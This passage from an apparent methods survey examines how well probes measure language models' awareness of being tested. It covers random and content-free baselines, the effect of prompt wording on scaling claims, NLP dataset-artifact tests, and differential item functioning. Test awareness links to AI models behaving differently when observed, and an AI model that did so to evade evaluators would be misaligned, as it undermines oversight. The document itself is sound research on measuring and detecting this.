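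These choices need a label for the unwanted property but no rewritten texts, so they are easy to apply when that property is layout or a recorded source. They don't always work. On the same model, choosing the probe with the smallest leak raised the sensitivity to negation in product reviews from 4 to 7 percent. The rule based on disagreeing texts can also fail, because a probe that measures only the unwanted property, with its sign reversed, would rank those texts perfectly. And a probe that passes the check for layout can still depend on vocabulary or another unlabelled cue.

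### Random directions

Another control keeps the real labels and replaces the probe's direction with a random one. Nguyen and colleagues drew random vectors with the same statistics as their test-awareness probe and applied them at the same layer. The random vectors reached an AUROC of 0.517, compared with 0.816 for the probe. The probe's score is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect format, because a probe trained on format would also beat a random vector.

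Random directions are more useful for judging weak effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested whether a probe's score predicted how openly a model discussed being tested. In four of the six models, random directions produced a stronger peak rank correlation across layers than the probe did. Without that comparison, the probe's peak of 0.188 in one model might look like a small but real effect.

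A random direction can separate two classes well above chance when the classes differ greatly. Let δ be the difference between their mean activations and Σ the covariance of the activations within a class. Noël shows that along a random direction, the squared distance between the class means, in units of the variance, averages about

d′² = |δ|² / tr(Σ),

where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. This corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0.25, for example, gives 0.57. For evaluation texts the formula predicts an average of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël measured 0.599.

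The usual way of reporting test awareness raises this baseline further. Several studies compute |AUROC − 0.5| at every layer and report the largest value. An AUROC of 0.35 then counts as much as 0.65, and each additional layer is another opportunity for a large value to occur by chance. Suppose a meaningless direction has an average AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the model has ten independent layers. The largest departure from 0.5 will typically be about 0.15, so the direction appears to have an AUROC of 0.65.

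Noël applied this reasoning to published scores from Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Manek built each probe from about 200 questions, taking the difference between the activations for two answer letters, one labelled as evaluation and one as deployment. Noël rebuilt the directions with the sign of each difference chosen at random:

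d = (1/n) Σ s_i(a_i − b_i),

where a_i and b_i are the activations for the two answers to question i, and s_i is +1 or −1. Noël calls such a direction content-free. It goes through the same prompts, layers and scoring as the real one.

Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the published figures, so Noël tested both on four Qwen2.5 models. Across these eight cases, the average score of the content-free directions was 70 to 116 percent of the published score. It exceeded the published score in two cases, both with the 7-billion-parameter model, where the averages were 0.220 and 0.203 and the published score was 0.190. Noël required a real score to exceed the content-free average by two standard deviations. One model met this standard with one layout and two others met it with the other layout, so none met it with both.

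The content-free directions still contain some content, because random signs rarely cancel exactly. Averaging with random signs shrinks the differences between questions as much as what they have in common, so the resulting direction contains roughly as much of the shared direction as a single question does. In Manek's data that is little, since Noël found a cosine of only 0.138 between the direction from one question and the direction from all of them. In a set where every pair points the same way, this control would be far too strict.

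The scoring texts help explain the high baseline. Manek and Noël both used the shared test-awareness set of 400 texts, in which the tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the rest are real users' requests. Noël could separate the two kinds almost perfectly by counting words, so any direction that responds to layout or source can score well on this set. With shuffled labels, the word counts scored only 0.515. Noël doesn't conclude that word counts beat the probes, because the word-count classifier was trained on labels from this set and the probes were not.

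### Thirty-six pairs of wordings

Published results conflict on whether larger models are more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 models from four families and concluded that awareness rises with size. Manek examined 11 models and found no steady trend in the Qwen2.5 family, while in the Gemma 2 family the best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. Each study built its probes from one fixed set of questions.

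Noël tested how much such a result depends on the wording that announces an evaluation. He wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. He used both introductions in a pair with the same task texts. For each pair and model, he took the difference between the average activations under the two introductions as a direction. He then scored all the directions on the shared set of 400 texts.

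The three pairs in the table use the same evaluation wording, which says that human supervisors are monitoring a trial. Each score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across the layers, and the last column gives the scores' correlation with the logarithm of model size.

| Wording for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
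| A model answering calls from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. The correlations published in both earlier studies fall within this range. A researcher who used only one pair could have reported that awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it, depending on the pair.

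The range alone is weak evidence because there are only four models. If four scores are independent normal noise, their correlation with size is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, so 36 random results would spread about as widely. Noël therefore split the scoring texts into halves and computed the slope for each pair of wordings in both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the smaller number of texts. A pair that favours large models on one half usually does so on the other, so the differences between wordings are mostly stable rather than noise from the choice of scoring texts.

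The directions also differ between pairs of wordings, with an average cosine of 0.37. Two directions from the same pair, built on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. This second figure is high partly because both introductions surround the same task, so most of what the task contributes cancels in the subtraction. A single task text is therefore almost enough to determine the direction.

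The correlation of 0.600 that Chaudhary and colleagues found between score and model size largely survived Noël's reanalysis. It fell only to 0.561 when he subtracted what a meaningless direction gains from picking the best layer, though he could not run the stricter test with random signs on those models. Manek's claim that the best layer moves earlier in larger models held up less well, because resampling the scoring texts typically moved the best layer across 26 percent of the model's depth.

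### Splitting the variance

Noël analyses the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in psychology for measurements that depend on choices made by the person measuring. The theory divides the variance of a score among the thing being measured, the conditions of measurement and their interactions. Here the thing being measured is the model, and the conditions are the wording and the texts. Each score is a sum of effects:

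score = mean + model + wording + text + (model × wording) + (model × text) + (wording × text) + remainder.

The interaction between model and wording causes most of the trouble. An invented example with two models and two wordings shows why.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The two models have the same average score, and so do the two wordings, but each wording makes a different model look twice as aware as the other. Adding more texts would make the four scores more precise without changing this pattern, so a researcher who used only wording 1 would become more confident that model A is more aware. Adding more wordings would bring the two models' averages closer to their true values.

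The generalizability coefficient estimates how reliably a design ranks the models, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. With k wordings and n blocks of texts it is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the interactions of model with wording and with text, and σ²_res is the remainder. More texts shrink only the terms divided by n, and the wording term stays at full size.

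Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for 0.8 percent of the variance. A design with one pair of wordings has a coefficient of 0.018. Unlimited texts would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that the interaction between model and wording is about 47 times as large as the variance between models. Unlimited wordings with the original texts would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80 because the interaction between model and text remains. If the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough to reach that standard.

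Noël built the 36 pairs from 12 introductions, so they don't count as 36 independent wordings. Treating them as independent would raise the coefficient of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629. This matters to anyone who creates many probes by recombining a few templates.

The main estimates are rough because they rest on four models from one family, Qwen2.5. Noël later repeated the experiment on two more families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The table uses the same calculation for all three families, which gives Qwen2.5 a coefficient of 0.012 instead of 0.018.

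| Family | Models | Range of correlations | Positive correlations | Variance between models | Coefficient, one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

Wording can reverse the trend in all three families, and a single pair always falls far short of the 0.80 standard. But the model's share of the variance is 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, so the 0.8 percent figure doesn't apply across families. In OLMo-2, ten wordings would meet the standard. Most pairs gave a positive correlation in every family, so there may be a real increase with size that one wording can't measure reliably. The shares also depend on the particular introductions Noël wrote, and a more uniform set would probably have produced a smaller wording effect.

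### Whole probes and single texts

Control tasks and random directions are used to evaluate a probe, and generalizability theory is used to evaluate a whole design, but DIF can be used to look for particular texts. Suppose a set of 400 chat messages includes ten requests in four-option form, and the probe gets only those ten wrong. Its accuracy is 97.5 percent, and if its accuracy on the control task is 50 percent, its selectivity is 47.5 points. Ten unrelated mistakes would give the same figures. Generalizability theory includes the interaction between model and text, but only as a single variance across all the texts. That variance could show that the models rank unusually on some texts, but not which texts those are.

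A paired DIF analysis compares the two versions of each text. With 100 models and the standard error of 0.063 from the earlier example, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in one text would be about four standard errors from zero. The same shift might not change any classifications, leaving accuracy and selectivity the same.

However, DIF analysis usually treats the probe as fixed, which is risky given Noël's results. In the additive model, a text's shift between formats is w·f, and w depends on the wording used to build the probe. A text that shifts strongly on one probe might not shift, or might shift the other way, on another probe for the same concept. An analyst should therefore repeat the DIF analysis with probes built from several wordings and report both the average shift and its spread. If a text is flagged with only one wording, the flag may reflect that probe more than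 the text.

Noël's design could also supply the many probes needed by an analyst who treats texts as the respondents. It gives 36 probes per model with little effort, but their errors are related because they share 12 introductions and the same task texts. Rewriting a request as an exam item changes its activation in many directions at once, so the shift along the probe could be compared with shifts along directions with random signs. If the text moves no further along the probe than along those directions, there is little reason to think the probe is especially sensitive to the text's format.

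None of this would rescue the shared set of 400 texts, where layout and label are almost completely confounded.

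## Tests for dataset artifacts in language processing

Researchers in natural language processing found confounds like the one in the shared test-awareness set years before anyone probed for test awareness. Most of their tests for these artifacts examine the texts rather than the activations, so a probe builder can run them before training a probe.

### Solving half of an inference problem

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). Choosing the right label should require both sentences. SNLI, a dataset from 2015, has about 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

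Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent on the two test sets, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35 percent.

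*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, its classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. It reached 69.0 percent accuracy on SNLI and 86.6 percent on another dataset, where the best published result was 80.6 percent. On the remaining four datasets, it gave every pair the same label.

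The cues came from the crowd workers' habits. Many wrote a contradiction by adding "no" or "nobody", an entailment by replacing "dog" with "animal", and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose. Length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60 percent of the entailments had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues traced some habits to the instructions, whose sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailments in the dataset. The wording of a prompt that asks a language model to write probe texts could introduce similar cues.

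They then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones. The best of three full systems scored 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. This suggests that the full systems used the same cues as the classifier, although some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested directly whether trained systems relied on shortcuts. The broadest of the three shortcuts they studied is to assume that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. This shortcut wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". Their test set, HANS, has 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest.

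Four systems trained on MultiNLI, including the language model BERT, were almost always right on sentence pairs where the shortcuts worked. Their accuracy was usually below 10 percent on pairs where the shortcuts failed, although guessing would have given 50 percent. Crowd workers scored about the same on both kinds of pair (75 and 77 percent), so the sentences' difficulty doesn't explain the gap. MultiNLI's training set contained 2,158 pairs that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it.

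Adding 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8 percent of the original training set, largely fixed the problem, but the fix did not fully generalize. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added pairs, BERT improved on several of them but scored 0 percent on passive sentences that were real entailments. The passive examples still in the added pairs were all non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes for prompt injection had a similar limit, helping most against the formatting they copied.

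### Artifacts in newer data

Datasets used with current models still often contain artifacts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. They trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer alone, covering its negations, hedging, length and vocabulary. The regression separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715, and negation contributed most.

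The same six features reached 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a benchmark of true and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the true ones. Two of the 13 other benchmarks were close to chance, at 0.525 and 0.509, so artifacts are not inevitable. Pairs of true and false answers are a natural choice for training a truth probe, but a probe trained on HaluEval QA could succeed by measuring length.

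Texts written by language models have artifacts as well. The 2024 study *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* trained classifiers on hypotheses from three models and found that the classifiers did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's human ones, which suggests that the models' texts share artifacts. Held-out probe texts from a second language model may therefore be a poor check on texts from the first.

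Dataset builders can also introduce a cue when they assemble material for one label. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines this in fact checking, where builders must construct insufficient evidence for the label "not enough information". If they construct every such case the same way, a system can learn to recognize that method.

A model may also score high on a public benchmark because the items were in its training data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses newly written items to separate this cause from dataset shortcuts. The distinction matters for test-awareness probes trained on published exam questions, because such a probe could be detecting that a question was in the model's training data, rather than the question's layout or the model's awareness of being tested.

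### Partial inputs for probe texts

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only a part of each text that shouldn't reveal the label. For a lie probe, that part could be the system prompt without the answer. In von Klinski and colleagues' original data, this baseline would have predicted the label perfectly. For a "being tested" probe, an analyst could replace every content word with a placeholder and keep the punctuation, line breaks and option letters. If a classifier can still separate the two classes, the layout predicts the label.

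This is more specific than the word counts that Noël and Wang and colleagues used, because a word-count classifier also uses words that express the concept itself. But predicting the labels successfully shows only that a cue is available, not that the probe uses it. Failing to predict them doesn't prove that the texts are free of cues, because some cues predict the label only in combination. Suppose the tests are exam items about cooking and chat messages about physics, while the ordinary requests are exam items about physics and chat messages about cooking. Neither layout nor topic alone predicts the label, but together they determine it.

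The split into easy and hard cases also works for probe texts. In the earlier set, 190 of 200 tests and 10 of 200 ordinary requests have four options, so a layout-only classifier gets 380 of the 400 texts right. The 20 hard texts are the ten tests in chat form and the ten requests with four options, and a probe that follows only the layout gets all of them wrong.

The mixed score T + 0.25N passes this check, because a cutoff of 0.5 classifies all 20 correctly.

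### A z-test for single features

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that needs only a count. If the two labels are equally common and a word carries no information about them, about half of the texts that contain the word should be positive. When a share p of n such texts is positive, the test statistic is

z = (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n).

Suppose the word "choices" occurs in 60 probe texts, of which 54 are tests. Then

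z = (0.9 − 0.5)/√(0.25/60) = 6.2.

An analyst who tests every word needs a strict threshold. With 2,000 different words, a significance level of 0.01 and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold is about 4.4, so "choices" is well above it. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, the threshold is about 5.0.

Small sets of probe texts limit what this statistical test can find. A word that occurs only in tests has a z of √n, so it must appear in at least 20 texts to exceed 4.4. The method would miss a telltale phrase shared by only twelve tests. Very common words, however, can exceed the threshold with only a slight imbalance. In SNLI, the words most strongly associated with the neutral label by this measure were "for" and "to".

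To test whether such words affect trained systems, Gardner and colleagues gave a system one word at a time and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The system trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when shown its high-z words than when shown its low-z words. A single word is an unnatural input, as they acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

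They also model how an imbalance arises. Suppose the person collecting texts rejects, with probability r, any ordinary request that contains "choices" and then draws another text. Tests then make up a share of 1/(2 − r) of the texts with that word, so a share of 0.9 corresponds to rejecting 89 percent of such requests. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share at 0.9 but raises z. With 240 texts containing the word instead of 60, z would be 12.4. A large z can therefore reflect a large dataset as much as a strong cue, so an analyst should report the share too.

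The feature can be a word, a four-option layout, an opening such as "Question:" or a length above the median. In the set with 190 four-option tests and 10 four-option requests, the layout has a z of 12.7.

The z-test and differential item functioning (DIF) analysis check different conditions. The z-test checks whether

P(label | feature) = P(label),

while DIF analysis checks whether

P(score | label, format) = P(score | label).

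Either condition can fail while the other holds. A probe trained elsewhere may add 0.25 to the score of every four-option text, even in a set where layout is balanced across labels. The word "choices" may also predict the label in a set of probe texts without affecting the probe's score.

### Is every correlation an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues treat any correlation between a single feature and the label as an artifact, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". In a dataset that tests understanding, words should therefore predict the label only in combination. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

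Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats two different kinds of word alike. Suppose 90 percent of reviews containing "pizza" are positive, because the reviewers like pizza, and so are 90 percent of reviews containing "delicious". If both words appear in the same number of reviews, they have the same z. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, while changing "delicious" to "greasy" usually reverses it.

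A feature can also affect the label without correlating with it. If half of the reviewers who write "delicious" put "isn't" before it, the word appears equally often in both classes and its z is zero, but changing the word would still reverse the opinion in every one of those reviews. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the subject, because the effect of changing a word can't be determined from the counts. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that features the label really depends on are the more common kind in language tasks.

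Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a dataset cannot be fully balanced. Their toy training set has four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, but a system could still memorise the pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but it would leave the system nothing to learn from.

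They also think that fully balancing a dataset is undesirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. Balancing the dataset to remove this cue would also remove useful knowledge.

Balancing many features at once is also impractical for probe texts. Three yes-or-no format features and the label give 16 combinations, or 25 texts for each in a set of 400. Ten features give 2,048 combinations, far more than the 400 texts. But a probe builder's task is easier than a general language benchmark builder's, because the target concept is narrower. The builder can use the z-test to list candidate features, decide which ones the concept's definition excludes, and balance only those. Whether to balance the four-option layout depends on how the builder has defined "being tested".

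Negation in TruthfulQA is a harder case. Many of the questions concern misconceptions, so an answer that begins with "No" is often right, as Namjoo and colleagues point out. The correlation is reasonable within that benchmark, but a truth probe that learned it would fail on ordinary facts, where true statements are not especially likely to be negative. A sensible origin is not enough reason to keep the cue if the probe must work on other texts.

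### Scoring texts by how easily a classifier learns them

The z-test identifies features, while two other methods score each text. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a classifier gave to each text's correct label after every pass through the training data. The average of these probabilities is the text's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Texts with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low values of both are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous.

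Hard-to-learn texts often have the wrong label. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1 percent of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of reasoning problems, and trained a detector to recognise the flipped items from a model's confidence in their labels. They then ran the detector on the original data and relabelled a sample by hand. In that sample, 67 percent of the flagged WinoGrande items were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13 percent of the others. For SNLI the figures were 76 and 4 percent.

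A logistic regression probe has a single best solution, so its path through training means little. An analyst could instead refit it on resampled texts and record the probability it gives to the label of each text left out. In the set with 190 four-option tests, a probe that follows the layout gives high probability to the labels of 380 texts and low probability to those of the 20 whose layout disagrees with their label. Those 20 could be mistaken for labelling errors, but they are the only texts that can separate the concept from the layout, so deleting them would leave the two completely confounded.

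Adversarial filtering removes texts that are easy to classify. The 2019 paper *WinoGrande* introduced a version called AFLite, which needs less computation than earlier filtering because it computes each text's embedding (a vector that represents it) once instead of retraining a large model in every round. AFLite repeatedly splits the texts at random, trains a linear classifier on one part and tests it on the other. A text's predictability is the share of its tests in which the classifier labels it correctly. AFLite removes the most predictable texts and repeats the process on the rest.

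Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. Accuracy fell from 92 to 62 percent on the filtered data. Training on the filtered set improved results on HANS, raising accuracy on one of its three shortcuts from 28.2 to 46.3 percent. A random subset of the same size gave 19.6 percent, so the gain came from the choice of pairs.

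AFLite is risky here because its linear classifier on fixed embeddings is practically a probe. If a model represents the target concept clearly, a linear classifier on its activations will label valid texts correctly nearly every time. AFLite would remove those texts because they are predictable. Filtering can also create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will then indicate that a pair is not a contradiction.

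Namjoo and colleagues avoid the first problem by filtering on their six surface features, which contain no information about truth as such. Their method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair of answers the score

b = Σ |β_f| |Δ_f|,

where β_f is the weight of feature f in the surface classifier and Δ_f is the standardised difference in that feature between the true and the false answer. The sum includes only features whose difference has the same direction in the pair as in the whole dataset. The method removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats, then restores any pairs that it can put back without exceeding the target.

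This left 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs and lowered the surface classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. AFLite lowered it only to 0.603 with the same number of pairs. Selecting questions by item response theory, as another group had done to make a short version of the benchmark, left the AUROC at 0.702. That method is designed to preserve models' scores and does not compare formats, so it was not designed to remove the cue.

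Namjoo and colleagues then ran an experiment that is close to a test of probe texts. They trained logistic regressions on the fixed representations of nine models, using the full set, the cleaned set or random sets of 476 pairs. They tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface style of TruthfulQA's true answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier chose the true answer in 26.7 percent of pairs after training on the full set, 45.0 percent after training on the cleaned set, and an average of 24.2 percent after training on random sets. Eight of the nine classifiers did better with the cleaned set than with the full set, five of them significantly. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, none of the nine changed significantly.

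Removing selected texts can therefore change what a probe learns. But the Llama classifier still did worse than guessing, so removing them didn't eliminate all of its dependence on style. The test also favoured this method, because the test pairs reversed the same six features that had guided the removal.

### Minimal edits

Another way to break a correlation is to edit a text just enough to change its label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3 percent on other originals but 55.7 percent on revised ones. Training on both kinds raised the scores to 81.7 and 92.0 percent.

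The combined set works because every word kept in the revision appears once with each label. If a negative review of a horror film is revised into a positive one, "horror" no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues also revised SNLI pairs, and the accuracy of a classifier given only the hypotheses fell from 69 percent to about chance when they trained it on the combined pairs.

Contrast sets use such edits for testing instead of training. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the label. A system passes a set only if it gets every version right. For many of the datasets, writing roughly 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work. Systems' performance fell by up to 25 percent on the contrast sets. Failing a set shows that the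 system has the wrong rule near that item, but passing proves little because nobody can write every possible variation.

Edits can introduce new artifacts if they always change the label, because the inserted words then become correlated with the new label. Under strong independence assumptions, *Competency Problems* derives a rule of thumb that an edit should change the label about half the time. In one edited dataset of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the label 43 percent of the time, and almost all single-word artifacts disappeared. In edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the artifacts were largely unchanged.

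For probe texts, half of the edits would change the concept and half would change something else. An editor could turn the bread request into a test by adding, "I'm checking whether chatbots know about sourdough." For comparison, another version could instead add a remark of similar length about the editor's kitchen. Each version needs a fresh label, because a small change can alter the concept by accident.

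### Comparison with DIF

The table compares these tests with a DIF analysis that gives every text in two formats.

| Test | What stays constant | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Nothing | A predictive part of the input |
| z-test | Nothing | Words and other features |
| Cartography | Nothing | Texts that are hard to learn |
| Adversarial filtering | Nothing | Texts that are easy to predict |
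| Minimal edits | Most of the wording and layout | Pairs that a system gets wrong |
| Two-format DIF | The concept | Texts whose score changes with format |

The artifact tests need no anchors or common scale, and most need only one model or none. They also work best where DIF fails. If all 200 tests have four options and all 200 requests are chat messages, a DIF analysis has nothing to compare, but the layout's z is 14.1 and a classifier given only the layout is right every time. An analyst should therefore run a partial-input baseline and a z-test before any DIF analysis.

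Their weakness is that a correlation with the label doesn't show how the probe treats a particular text. All 190 four-option tests in the earlier example support the shortcut equally, so a predictability score can't show which of them would keep a high probe score if the options were removed.

Tests that use minimal edits are the most similar to DIF. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the label, from invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect it. Contrast sets are mainly sensitivity tests, and two-format DIF is an invariance test. An editor can combine the two designs by writing each task in all four combinations of label and format. A probe with the score T + 0.25N would give these results.

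| | Chat message | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0 | 0.25 |
| Test | 1 | 1.25 |

Comparing scores across a row shows that the format adds 0.25, and comparing them down a column shows that the concept adds 1 in both formats. Subtracting the scores of a contrast pair in a single format therefore cancels the layout's contribution. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe classifies all four versions correctly and passes the contrast set, even though it scores every four-option text too high. It would fail only if the layout added more than 0.5, which would push the ordinary request over the cutoff.

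The designs give the same result for nonuniform DIF. If the four-option test scores 1.05 instead of 1.25, format adds 0.25 to the request and 0.05 to the test, a difference of 0.20. The concept adds 1 in chat form and 0.8 in four-option form, also a difference of 0.20. The two differences are equal for any four scores, because both calculations add and subtract the same numbers.

Contrast sets and DIF analysis still use the scores differently. A contrast set tests whether one system gets every version of a task right. A DIF analysis measures how much each task's scores change with format, estimates the error from many models or resampled probes, and compares the task with others. With 100 tasks in four versions each, an analyst could do both with the same 400 scores per model.

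## From a flagged text to a faulty one

A flag from a DIF analysis shows that a text behaves differently from comparable texts, but not why. The bread request may stand out because of its four options, because a rewrite changed its meaning, or because it expresses the target concept in a way few other texts do. An analyst who deletes it without checking may remove a good example of the concept.

### Benign and adverse DIF

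A guide from Columbia University's school of public health distinguishes benign from adverse differential item functioning (DIF). DIF is benign if the item measures a real part of the trait that shows up differently in the two groups, and adverse if the difference comes from something outside the trait. Shealy and Stout treat that outside factor as a second, nuisance dimension.

Suppose a set of deceptive texts has 90 outright lies and ten misleading omissions, and the builder's definition covers both. Probes from two model families respond equally to the lies, but one family's probes respond more strongly to the omissions, by 1 in log odds. If the analyst sets the average shift to zero, the omissions appear shifted by +0.9 and the lies by −0.1 (2.1 and 0.2 in delta units, ignoring sign). With enough models, the ten omissions fall in class C. In a set with 50 of each, the omissions would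 appear shifted by +0.5 and the lies by −0.5 (1.2 in delta units), and no text would reach class C. The analysis flags the omissions in the original set largely because they are rare.

The numbers would be the same if the ten texts were ordinary lies in a template that affected only one family's probes. The DIF would then be adverse, and the analyst would have to read the texts to distinguish the two cases.

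### Words that predict DIF

Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict differential item functioning (DIF) from the wording of school test questions, and their results suggest that much DIF is benign. The predictions were most accurate for DIF between girls and boys and least accurate for DIF between Native American and white students. The second comparison had the fewest questions and the fewest students per question, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

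Maeda and Lu then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of the text. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with DIF in favour of girls, and words such as "growth", "rounded" and "nearest" with DIF in favour of boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Writing questions are a minority of the test, so the analysis flags them, as it flagged the omissions. But the test's designers included writing on purpose, and removing those questions would make the test worse.

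Other words look more like signs of unfair content. The phrase "dog walks" counted against students with disabilities, some of whom may be unable to walk a dog. Words such as "a" and "for" were probably noise.

Maeda and Lu read the word lists themselves and concluded, without an independent review, that most of the words reflect intended subtopics. The word scores were unstable. When they retrained the model with a different random seed, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.60. They also warn that a word can predict DIF without causing it. For example, "read the following story" may predict DIF because one group is better at reading stories, in which case deleting the phrase would not change the DIF.

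For probe texts, such a word list can suggest why the texts were flagged. If they share "Question:" and "(A)", format is a likely cause. If they share "left out" and "didn't mention", they may be examples of a rare form of deception. A probe builder can then change the wording and measure the response again, which Maeda and Lu couldn't do with past exams.

### Flagging flawed benchmark questions

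The closest test of item flagging on AI data comes from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 40 to 91 language models to each of nine benchmarks and calculated three statistics for every question:

- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. A tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong answer as a continuous quantity cut at a threshold, and estimates how closely two such quantities are related.
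- The scalability coefficient, which compares the question's total covariance with the other questions to what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation, which is the correlation between success on the question and the total score.

All three rest on the assumption that a benchmark measures one ability. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of reporting only a total score. If that score contains everything the answers reveal about a model's ability θ, then p_j, the chance of success on question j, must follow the same formula that Dhar and colleagues used, with one ability per model and one difficulty per question. This chance rises with θ for every question. If answers to different questions are otherwise independent, then

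Cov(X_j, X_k) = Cov(p_j, p_k) ≥ 0,

where X_j is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Models that do well on one question should therefore tend to do well on any other, and a question with low or negative correlations is suspect.

For each benchmark, experts examined the 50 questions whose tetrachoric correlations looked most suspicious. In the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 were flawed, a precision of 84 percent. Some questions were ambiguous, some had the wrong answer in the key, and others were graded incorrectly. For example, one question gave prices in the form "$0.25", but the grader rejected "$7.00" because the key said "7". Stanford AI Lab notes in an article on the work that finding such grading errors requires reading the models' answers as well as the question and its key.

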